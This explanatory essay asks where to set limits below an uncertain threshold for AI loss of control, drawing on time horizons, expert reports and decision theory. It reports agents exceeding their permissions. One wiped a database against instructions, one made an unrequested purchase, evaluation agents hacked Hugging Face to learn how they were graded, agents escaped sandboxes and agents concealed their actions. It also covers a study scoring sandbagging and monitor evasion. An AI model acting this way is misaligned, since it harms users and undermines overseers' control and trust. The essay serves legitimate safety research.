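# Setting safety margins below an uncertain threshold for AI loss of control

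## What does it mean to set a margin below an unknown danger point?

AI systems differ in how much they do without a person directing or approving each step. A chatbot that answers a question leaves every action to its user, while an agent (a system that takes actions itself) may spend hours writing software, sending messages or buying things. Many researchers worry that beyond some level of independence and ability, the danger point, people could lose control of such systems and fail to get it back. Nobody knows where that point is, so a government or company that wants to stay below it has to set a limit based on an estimate. The safety margin is the distance between that limit and its best estimate of the danger point.

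AI developers are now discussing this choice in public. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some concrete milestone. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once models' log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he does not know what those capabilities will be.

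The first objections were about using perplexity as the measure. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, David Manheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models split each word into more fragments than OpenAI's do. That lowers their perplexity per fragment, so a comparison that ignored this difference would place them nearer to any fixed limit. Defenders of the proposal replied that the correction is easy. A harder problem is that perplexity does not depend on the second stage of training, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In that stage, models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so two models with equal perplexity could differ a good deal in what they can do.

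### What counts as losing control

Loss of control here means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Official definitions disagree on whether control must also be hard to regain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers cases where humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, observe that a model that cheats on a test would meet the European definition, read literally. It would not come close to meeting the report's definition.

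To find out what people mean by "loss of control", Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, 12 of them detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. They sorted these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and arrived at three degrees of loss of control.

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can easily stop. A coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
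- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery is slow even after people pull the systems offline.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as harm can be. Human extinction is the main example.

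Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded, four were strict, and none was a mere deviation. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure that Stix and colleagues took from an American government assessment of national-level disasters and adjusted for inflation. They do not present any of their boundaries as exact. A weakness of their method is that they used the same economic estimate for persistence and severity, so an expensive accident that people ended within an afternoon would still score as persistent. The graph therefore does not really measure persistence, which is the more interesting of the two for a question about control.

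The danger threshold is the unknown level of autonomy and ability beyond which loss of control becomes a real possibility. Its location depends on which degree of loss of control one has in mind. Deviations already happen, so if they counted, we would already be past the threshold and could not set a margin below it. Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees, and a margin only makes sense for those. They also warn that control may slip away gradually, with no identifiable moment of loss, in which case a single threshold is a simplification.

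### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes the threshold in terms of three properties, which can be pictured as overlapping circles. Autonomy is how far a system acts over time without human direction or approval. Generality is how many different kinds of task it can do. Intelligence is its competence at cognitive tasks. Humans combine all three to a high degree, and Aguirre locates the danger of AI where all three circles overlap.

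Systems with only one of the three properties (autonomy, generality and high capability) are the least problematic. The essay's ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, gives as examples an auction-bidding bot (only autonomous), a small language model (only general) and AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players (highly capable, but only at Go). Systems with two of the properties have wider uses and carry more risk. Aguirre argues that the "gate" should stay closed to systems that have all three and match or surpass the best human experts at nearly everything.

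Aguirre also bases a regulatory scheme on this picture. It relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Strong properties | Example | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Simple software | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
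| Two | MuZero, which learns to play many games | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | A general agent at expert level | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that risk stays below a set level, plus an off-switch nobody can remove |

Above all of these levels, the scheme flatly prohibits, pending international agreement, any model that takes more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train or runs at more than 10^20 operations a second. The scheme is slightly looser than a closed gate, because a developer with a strong enough safety case could in principle get a system in the overlap approved.

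The tests for "strong" are rough. Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant oversight, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Intelligence is strong if it matches a human expert's. By these tests, the leading agents of late 2026 are arguably in the overlap already, at least for software work, but that doesn't show that they have passed the danger threshold. The circles rank systems by how much worry they deserve. They don't measure how far a system is from the threshold, so nobody can use them to work out a margin.

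Unlike the other two properties, autonomy is something people can partly grant or withhold. Stix and colleagues separate what a system is able to do from its affordances (the tools and access it has) and its permissions (what its operators authorise it to do with them). An agent might be able to log in to a social media site and read it, but lack permission to post. A limit on autonomy can therefore apply to ability, which is mostly fixed in training, or to permission, which an operator can change quickly.

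### Four quantities on one line

Suppose a town has lost the plans for an old bridge. A surveyor thinks it might give way at about 40 tonnes, but would not be surprised by 25 or 60. The council bans vehicles over 20 tonnes and installs a roadside scale, which can read up to 15 per cent too low. A 20-tonne truck might therefore read as 17 tonnes, so the council tells its inspectors to stop any truck that reads 17 or more.

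```
0                17 20   25             40                 60  tonnes
|----------------|--|----[--------------|-------------------]
                 T  L                   E
```

E is the best estimate of the danger threshold, and the brackets enclose the surveyor's range. The threshold itself is not marked because nobody knows where it is. L is the limit, the level that the rule forbids anyone to exceed. T is the trigger, the measured result at which somebody has to act. The truck's true level, its actual weight, is also unknown. A truck measured at 16 tonnes may weigh nearly 19.

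Discussions of AI often confuse a limit with the point where disaster begins, and a test score with the system's real ability. A model's real ability is what it could do with the best prompting, tools and further training that anyone might give it. Like a scale that reads low, a test usually shows less than that. Evaluators call the difference the elicitation gap.

The council's margin is 20 tonnes if one measures from the limit to the surveyor's estimate, and 23 if one measures from the trigger. The two stretches of that distance guard against different kinds of ignorance. The three tonnes between trigger and limit are there because the scale errs. The 20 tonnes between limit and estimate are there because nobody understands the bridge. A perfect scale would let the council raise the trigger to 20, and it would teach the council nothing about when the bridge falls down. The same goes for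 AI: better tests of what models can do would justify a smaller gap between trigger and limit, while leaving the danger threshold as obscure as before. (What evidence there is about its location comes in the next section.)

The council could set the limit too high or too low. If the surveyor was badly mistaken and the bridge gives way at 18 tonnes, a driver with a 19-tonne truck can obey the limit and still end up in the river. A margin measured from a mistaken estimate may give no protection. If the bridge would hold 60 tonnes, farmers with 30-tonne loads spend years driving the long way round unnecessarily. With AI, a limit that is too high permits systems that people cannot control, and one that is too low forbids systems that would have been safe and useful. Nobody can tell from the limit alone whether it is too high or too low.

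There are two broad policies for setting a limit under these conditions. Precautionary placement sets the limit low and raises it only on evidence of safety. Manheim argues for something close to the most extreme version in a comment on his own post, where he says the right starting point is to stop all training until there are agreed rules. Permissive placement sets the limit high, or sets none, and imposes or lowers one only on evidence of danger. In its simplest form, developers build what they like until a test or an accident gives someone a reason to stop them.

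### Time horizon as a stand-in

Placing AI systems on a line like the bridge's requires a unit. The most familiar candidate is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Later examples use it as a stand-in for autonomy and ability, though there is no agreement that it measures danger.

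METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software and research, then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the curve gives the chance of success as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, whatever β is. With β at 1, chosen here only to keep the arithmetic simple, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

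In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, which had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

A time horizon is attractive for setting a limit because it is one number, in a unit everybody understands, with several years of data behind it, and it has something to do with how much work a system can carry through alone. But in a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) stressed that a horizon of so many hours is not the length of time an AI can work independently. The hours are how long the tasks take humans, and models usually finish much faster. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. Those for using a computer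 by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A single horizon is therefore weak evidence of how general a system's abilities are, and it is no evidence of what permissions the system has or whether it would resist correction.

A 50 per cent success rate is also an odd measure of danger, since control might need to fail only once to cause harm. METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length to measure horizons at 99 per cent reliability, and no such collection exists.

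Measurements of a model's capability are also imprecise. Suppose a regulator had set a time horizon limit of eight hours when METR tested Claude Opus 4.5. The best estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, well under the limit. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the test could not rule out a true level of more than twice the limit. The estimates also depend on the method of analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a single modelling mistake had cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

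## What is known about where loss of control would begin?

The question of where the danger threshold lies predates today's agents. In *Where are the red lines for AI?*, Karl von Wendt (2022) asked what a global law against building dangerous AI should forbid. The obvious examples of AI at the time were GPT-3 and MuZero.

Von Wendt could not say where loss of control would begin, but suggested seven properties that might matter. Other things being equal, a system is more dangerous if it can do more kinds of task, is more complex, is harder to interpret, has more knowledge of the world, has more computing power or continues to change more after training. The seventh property is strategic awareness, which means that the system includes itself in its plans, so staying switched on can become a step in a plan.

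Von Wendt expected the danger to begin below human-level ability in most domains, because by the time a system matched people at its weakest skills, it would be far ahead of them in memory and speed. A system that was superhuman only at strategy and persuasion might manipulate people into a nuclear war even if it couldn't recognise an image. One commenter objected that an AI trained to predict what a skilled human would do next might reach human level nearly everywhere and still behave like a human. If so, no level of ability is dangerous in itself, and the system's inclinations also matter.

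### Edge, slope or shifting surface

There may not be a single threshold. Von Wendt conceded that there would probably be "gray areas where the territory becomes increasingly dangerous", and the safety margin depends heavily on how the danger increases across them.

If the threshold were sharp, with controllable systems just below it and uncontrollable ones just above, people would learn very little by approaching it until it was too late. Protection would have to come entirely from staying well below the threshold, so the margin would need to cover most of the uncertainty about where it is.

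If risk rises gradually with an AI's ability, there is no natural place to stop. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and set the limit at the level of ability that carries that much risk. Going slightly past the limit does slightly more harm, and small accidents should come before large ones. A narrower safety margin is therefore tolerable, provided people respond to the small accidents.

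Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, think the events of summer 2026 support something like a gradual onset. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. The public learned of such behaviour while agents were still "far from causing serious harm" and bad at covering their tracks. This is decent evidence that the behaviour grows gradually, but weaker evidence that the harm would. If agents got better at covering their tracks, fewer incidents would be visible, so the problem could seem to be growing more slowly even as its growth sped up.

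Gradual progress can also produce something close to a sharp threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that to escape control, an AI system would have to use several abilities in sequence, over a long time and in the real world. If this took ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success, a system that managed each step 70 per cent of the time would complete all ten about 3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent a step, it would complete them about 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, about 90 per cent of the time. Improvements that look modest on any single test could therefore take the system from almost certain failure to probable success.

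The evidence best fits a capability threshold that shifts with the model's propensities and the setting in which it is deployed. The International AI Safety Report lists three conditions for loss of control: the system is capable enough, it has a propensity to use its capabilities against human control, and people deploy it where it has the access to do harm. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, likewise requires both capability and propensity. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds people's ability to intervene in the surrounding system. A model safely below the threshold could therefore cross it without becoming more capable, for example because an operator gave it the administrator password. If so, a limit on capability alone has no fixed safety margin. The rule would also have to specify permissions and safeguards,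 or assume the worst ones the model is likely to encounter.

Von Wendt deliberately left access to the outside world off the list of properties, reasoning that an AI that would be dangerous with internet access is dangerous without it, since someone can connect it later, just as dynamite is dangerous even with no match nearby. A commenter objected that dynamite is explosive from the moment it is made, whereas a learning system may need long contact with the world to become dangerous. Both views have some force, but they apply to different limits. Von Wendt's is the safer assumption for a limit on what people may build, while a limit on what an operator may let a finished system do should mainly regulate permissions. Even then, an operator can't assume that a system has only the access people meant to give it. In the Hugging Face case, the agent had no legitimate basis for reaching the open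 internet, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out.

### Why nobody can name a level

Stix and colleagues looked for capability levels at which loss of control becomes a realistic threat and concluded that present methods cannot establish them. Researchers disagree about which capabilities are necessary for loss of control. Even the two definitions that came out of broad consultation, the European code's and the International AI Safety Report's, come with different lists. Researchers also disagree about what each capability consists of. For example, many worry about AI systems that can spread and maintain themselves without help, but they disagree about whether such a system would need to copy itself. Even if researchers agreed on a list, they still could not say what level of each capability would make loss of control a realistic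 threat.

A moderate ability to deceive combined with moderate hacking skill may be more dangerous than a high level of either alone. Thresholds set for single capabilities usually don't cover such combinations.

Companies have published thresholds, but these measure things other than loss of control. In the 2025 policies that Stix and colleagues compared, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress over historical rates. Neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress was important news about the pace of research, but only indirect evidence about control.

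The experimental evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence rather than an estimate of low probability.

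Two of the eight properties show how unsettled the evidence is. There were only two studies of autonomous replication, and their results pointed in opposite directions. On situational awareness (such as whether a model can tell that someone is testing it), Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence leaned against models having it, because the positive studies could not separate self-knowledge from memorised test questions. Someone grading the same studies more leniently could have reached the opposite conclusion. The International AI Safety Report, however, found that leading models were starting to show situational awareness reliably. This difference may be partly because Uuk and colleagues covered only models released up to mid-2025.

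None of the 19 studies got the top grade for holding up outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible study could get it for the most dangerous properties. The most convincing test of whether an AI can copy itself across the internet and resist removal would be to let one try. Evidence will therefore probably stay thin where regulators most want it, and if they wait to act until somebody has located the threshold, an accident could happen first.

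### Scoring motive, capability and evasion

The most direct attempt to measure the shifting surface appeared in November 2026. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They borrowed an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct needs a motive, the capability to act and weak control, and divided these three factors into 13 measurable aspects:

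- Misaligned motive (M) covers curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy.
- Harm-enabling capability (C) covers autonomy, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Monitoring evasion (E) covers situational awareness, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), deception, persuasion and sabotage.

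They used 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. One self-preservation task takes a dilemma to which a model always gives the same answer, attaches a threat to the model's own survival to that answer, and counts how often the model switches. For sandbagging, they asked the same hazardous questions twice, telling the model once that it was under evaluation and once that nobody was monitoring it, and looked for a drop in accuracy under evaluation. They averaged the results within each factor and multiplied:

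score = M × C × E

Multiplication means that a model with almost no misaligned motive gets a score near zero, however capable it is.

To check whether the score predicts failure, Huang and colleagues put the models through 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case only if it achieved a harmful objective and a second AI system, acting as monitor, missed it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. Because the sample was only thirteen models, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from about 0.54 to 0.95 by the usual formula. When the researchers treated each model in each scenario as a separate point, the correlation fell to 0.57.

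Capability alone did not explain the differences in failure rates. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often because it was more prone to evade its monitor. Most models could tell they were being monitored (average situational awareness was 0.71), but far fewer acted on it (average sabotage was 0.21). Huang and colleagues then retrained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on its worst motives and told the monitor which tricks to expect, which reduced the model's failure rate from 32 to 22 per cent. In effect, they moved the danger point with little change in the model's ability, as its average on general ability tests went from 86.2 to 85.7.

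Under the formula, the capability at which a model becomes dangerous depends heavily on its motive and evasion. Suppose, for illustration, that control starts to fail at a score of 0.2. A model with 0.5 for both motive and evasion reaches that score when its capability is 0.8. With 0.6 for both, the capability needed falls to 0.56. With 0.4 for both, it rises to 1.25, which is off the scale, so that model has no capability threshold.

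The real scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, which Huang and colleagues consider too low to enable loss of control. They may be right, but the scores are less reassuring than they seem. A model that gets 0.55 on all three factors scores only 0.17. The simulations also compare models with one another, so they cannot show the score at which people would lose control. In at least some cases, the instructions told the model to misbehave, for example by archiving malicious code in a hidden folder. Failing such a test partly reflects obedience, so it is poor evidence of what the model would do without that instruction.

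### Expert opinion from 2025 to late 2026

In 2025, Stix and colleagues described an apparent consensus among experts that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The International AI Safety Report made the same judgement in February 2026. Agents lost track of long tasks, could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers, and usually failed in basic ways or got caught when they tried to deceive anyone. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described current capabilities as insufficient for loss of control. These three statements are closer to one repeated judgement than to independent ones, because Stix and colleagues and the Singapore document both cite the International AI Safety Report series for the point.

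Some of the February report's reasoning is now out of date. It called long-term autonomous operation "not yet feasible", but by November METR estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models. These measure task length rather than running time, but "reliably fail on longer tasks" no longer describes these models well. Containment has also failed outside the laboratory. By 9 September, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents in which agents had got out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported one of the summer's cases, in which agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

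AI agents still seem unable to hide their actions effectively. METR's running list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 25 cases in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and took steps to hide the fact. In five of them, the deception could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But in these 25 cases, no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is partly reassuring, but the list includes only incidents that people noticed, and an agent that successfully wiped its logs would be hard to detect.

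Experts now disagree mostly about what the incidents mean. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers largely see a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly, while security practitioners largely see companies that skipped basic precautions. If the security practitioners are right, taking those precautions would raise the threshold for loss of control considerably, but if the safety researchers are right, the precautions will achieve less with each new generation of models. Kapoor and Narayanan lean towards the security view and are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace, given investment. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how fast abilities such as hacking could improve. It is fair to give this revision some extra weight because it comes from people who expected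 slow change.

### Putting the uncertainty into numbers

Someone who has to set a limit can at least write down where they believe loss of control would begin. That point shifts with safeguards and permissions, so the estimates below assume the safeguards of late 2026 and the permissions that companies ordinarily give their agents. They use time horizon as the scale, despite its faults, and count only bounded or strict loss of control. The numbers are one possible set, and no experiment produced them.

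The first possibility is that no threshold exists on this scale, because control keeps pace or because longer tasks are not what makes a system dangerous. Given Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism, this possibility should get more than a token probability, say 10 per cent.

If there is a threshold, estimating it requires a median, a level that the threshold is equally likely to be above or below. Models at 27 hours have caused trouble that people could stop, and they are still bad at hiding what they did, which suggests that the threshold is more likely above 27 hours than below. A median of 400 hours, or ten working weeks, is defensible, but so are medians of 100 and 2,000 hours.

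The spread should therefore be very wide, with the middle 90 per cent running from, say, about 20 hours to about 8,000 hours (four working years). The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, but at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models would cross it in about two and a half years.

If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the horizon by equal amounts, the chance that the threshold lies below a horizon of *h* hours is

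(1 − *n*) × Φ(ln(*h*/*m*) / *s*)

where *n* is the chance of no threshold (0.1), *m* is the median (400), *s* is the spread (1.8 gives the range above) and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

| Time horizon | Chance that the threshold is lower |
|---|---|
| 27 hours | 6% |
| 100 hours | 20% |
| 400 hours | 45% |
| 2,000 hours | 73% |

The top row gives the chance that the best public models have already passed the threshold unnoticed, which is 6 per cent. This number follows from the others, so it can't be chosen separately. With a median of 100 hours, it would be 21 per cent. Anyone who finds 6 per cent far too high would need to raise the median or narrow the spread, and give evidence for the change.

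People could pass the threshold without noticing, because passing it makes loss of control a real possibility but does not cause it immediately. Stix and colleagues compare this to sitting on a powder keg, where nothing happens until a malfunction or a misaligned goal supplies the spark. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control has no agreed scale and may already be unsafe, even if it has stopped growing. People may also miss the signs. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

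The absence of a disaster is weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 6 per cent chance that current systems are past the threshold, and that systems past it have a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of control that everyone can see. By Bayes' rule, a year in which nothing happens should lower the 6 per cent only to about 5.4 per cent.

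## How do the costs of the two possible errors set the limit?

A 6 per cent chance of having passed the danger threshold does not settle where the limit should go. A patient might accept a 6 per cent risk of death from an operation that cures cancer, but not from one that straightens a nose. Setting a limit takes two more numbers: what a little more autonomy is worth, and what loss of control would cost. The usual way to combine them is to weight each outcome by its probability and choose the limit with the best average result. (People who distrust the probabilities have other rules, which come in the next section.)

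### A fixed cost for crossing

Suppose developers use all the autonomy that the limit, *L*, allows, and each step up the scale is worth *b*. If *L* turns out to be above the threshold, the expected cost is *C*, however far above it is. For example, if crossing the threshold leads to disaster only half the time, *C* is half the cost of the disaster.

*F*(*L*) is the chance that the threshold lies below the limit. The density *f*(*L*) is how fast that chance grows as the limit rises. The average result is

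*b* × *L* − *C* × *F*(*L*)

Raising the limit by a small step gains *b* times the step, and adds *f*(*L*) times the step to the chance of losing *C*. The limit should rise until the two balance:

*b* = *C* × *f*(*L*)

If *C* is large and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, two limits satisfy this equation, one on each side of the curve's peak. The best limit is the lower one. Stopping at the upper one is the worst choice, because developers would have taken most of the risk and still given up the benefits of going further.

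If everyone knew where the threshold was, the best limit would be just below it. When the threshold is uncertain, the chance of disaster rises gradually as the limit rises. A commenter on Pannell Discussions' *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012) described this as a marginal change in the probability of a non-marginal change. In an example from Pannell Discussions, stopping a variable from rising from 0.49 to 0.51 prevents a certain disaster if the threshold is known to lie between them, but cuts the chance of disaster by only 4 per cent if the threshold is uncertain. The best estimate of the threshold is therefore not a special point, and when *C* is large the limit should be far below it.

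### An invented example

We can measure autonomy in doublings of the time horizon, starting from one hour, so that two hours is one doubling and 256 hours is eight. If the threshold follows a bell curve with a median of eight doublings and a spread (standard deviation) of two, there is about a two-thirds chance that it lies between 64 and 1,024 hours. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the stakes, *C*/*b*, which are the number of doublings' worth of benefit that a loss of control would wipe out.

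| Stakes (*C*/*b*) | Spread | Best limit | Chance that the threshold is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 doublings | 2.8 hours | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 1 doubling | 23 hours | 0.03% |
| 100 | 2 doublings | 8.6 hours | 0.7% |

Halving the uncertainty raises the limit about eightfold, while cutting the stakes tenfold raises it only threefold. The reason is visible in the formula for the margin, in doublings, where *s* is the spread:

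margin = *s* × √(2 ln(*C* / (*b* × *s* × √(2π))))

The safety margin is proportional to the spread, but it depends on the stakes only through the square root of a logarithm, so even a large change in the stakes has a small effect. On these assumptions, research that narrows down the threshold would let a regulator permit more autonomy than would preparations that made a disaster a tenth as harmful.

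All three limits are below the 27 hours that the best public models have reached. The wider curve from the previous section, with stakes of 1,000, gives a limit of about 1.4 hours. Anyone who thinks today's models fall within a sensible limit must assume lower stakes or a higher threshold than these calculations do.

The comparison between uncertainty and stakes also depends on the shape of the curve. A heavy-tailed curve gives more weight to values far from the centre, which a bell curve treats as extremely rare. Replacing the bell curve in the first row of the table with Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, lowers the best limit from 2.8 hours to six and a half minutes. Both curves have the same median and put the middle half of the probability between about 100 and 650 hours.

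With this curve, halving the uncertainty raises the limit to 2.4 hours, while cutting the stakes tenfold raises it to 4.7 hours. Cutting the stakes now has the larger effect, the reverse of the earlier result. Two experts could agree on the most likely location of the threshold and on the middle half of the range, yet recommend limits that differ by a factor of 26 because they disagree about very low thresholds, where there is hardly any evidence.

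### A cost that grows with distance

Crossing may instead cost more the further one goes. Suppose each step of safe autonomy that a limit forbids costs *u*, and each step past the threshold costs *o*. Raising the limit slightly saves *u* if the threshold is still above it and costs *o* if the threshold is below it. These balance when

*F*(*L*) = *u* / (*u* + *o*)

Shopkeepers can use the same rule to decide how many newspapers to order, by weighing the cost of running out against the cost of unsold copies. If the two errors are equally bad, the limit sits at the median, which is 256 hours in the example. If a step too high is nine times as bad as a step too low, the limit sits at the tenth percentile, about 43 hours. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit sits at the first percentile, about 10 hours. A regulator who accepts a 1 per cent chance of being above the threshold is therefore treating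 overshooting as 99 times as bad as undershooting, and ought to be able to defend that ratio.

Human extinction fits the fixed cost better, since it cannot get worse as a system goes further past the threshold. The growing cost fits a bounded loss of control, in which a more capable system would do more damage before people contained it. In both cases, the trigger has to be set even lower because test results can be wrong.

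### "We have come this far safely"

As far as anyone knows, developers have extended horizons from under an hour to 27 hours without a bounded or strict loss of control. That record may not be enough to conclude that the next doubling is probably safe too.

Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, worked out how much survival should change one's mind. The example there is a reservoir that saltwater will ruin if users draw too much from it. If use up to a level *s* has proved safe, the chance that a further step *d* crosses the threshold is

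(*F*(*s* + *d*) − *F*(*s*)) / (1 − *F*(*s*))

Passing a level without losing control rules out any threshold at or below it and raises the probabilities of all higher thresholds by the same proportion. It doesn't show whether the threshold is just ahead or far off. Diekert compares this to blowing up a balloon, which gives no sign of when it will burst.

In the invented example with a spread of two doublings, there was a 7.8 per cent chance at the outset that the threshold lay between 27 and 54 hours. Reaching 27 hours safely raises that chance to 8.3 per cent, so the next doubling looks slightly more dangerous, even though the median estimate of the threshold has risen from 256 to 280 hours. That doubling is worth taking only if its chance of crossing the threshold is below *b*/*C*, so the harm from a loss of control would have to be less than about 12 times the benefit of one doubling.

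People can take reassurance about the next step from having avoided loss of control so far if the most dangerous stretch is behind them. Suppose someone gives even odds that there is no threshold, and otherwise accepts the same curve. The chance that the next doubling crosses a threshold is then 4 per cent at 27 hours, 13 per cent at 256 hours and 4 per cent again at 2,000 hours. Having come this far safely would be a good reason for reassurance at 2,000 hours but a poor one at 27, because the risk per doubling is still going to rise.

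If crossing the threshold has an immediate effect, survival also means that there is no reason to retreat. Liski and Salanié (2026) prove a version of this result in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, building on earlier work on environmental thresholds. Someone who has gone further than they should have and survived does best to stay where they are, because they have already taken the risk of getting there. The 2.8-hour limit would then not be a reason to withdraw models at 27 hours.

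Disaster may come long after people pass the threshold. Liski and Salanié use the "legacy" of the past to mean the chance that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe. This chance grows with each new step and shrinks as time passes without a disaster, so recent steps add more to it than equally large steps taken long ago.

Suppose horizons doubled every four months until they reached 27 hours, and that a system past the threshold takes two years on average to cause a visible disaster. On the invented curve, the chance that the threshold is below 27 hours is 5.2 per cent before counting the lack of a disaster so far. Counting it lowers the chance only to about 4.6 per cent, because most of the risky steps were taken in the past few months. If developers stopped at 27 hours for two years and no disaster occurred, the chance would fall to about 1.7 per cent. A pause can therefore provide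 evidence that continued progress cannot, even if nobody does safety research during it.

This assumes that stopping adds no new risk. Crépin and Nævdal's *Inertia Risk* (2020) drops that assumption by adding a delay between the physical cause and the hazard. In their climate model, warming builds up stress that can trigger a catastrophe even after the temperature has stabilised (Stockholm Resilience Centre, *Adding realism to risks*, 2019). Something similar could happen with AI if abilities stopped improving but companies kept giving the models more access and work. A pause without incidents would then be weaker evidence of safety, and the danger could keep growing during it.

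### What tipping-point economics proves about caution

Economists who study fisheries, lakes and the climate have found that a possible catastrophe does not always justify more caution. In *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010) modelled someone harvesting a resource that might suddenly change for the worse, and found four different answers to how much caution the risk justifies.

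| What the change does | Harvesting does not affect the risk | Harvesting raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys the stock | Harvest more | Could go either way |
| Makes the stock grow more slowly | No change | Harvest less |

The top row is surprising because a landowner whose forest may burn down has a reason to cut the timber early, since trees saved for later may never be sold. If heavy harvesting also makes the disaster more likely, the landowner has a conflicting reason to hold back. The bottom right-hand case has no such conflict, so caution is best. De Zeeuw and Zemel, in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, also find that caution is best when the change is a sudden jump in the damage from pollution.

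A limit on AI matters only if it affects the risk, so the right-hand column applies. Oddly, the theorem supports caution more strongly against a disaster that leaves something to manage than against one that ends everything. This is partly because the model counts a total collapse only as lost income, with no separate cost for deaths, whereas *C* can include them.

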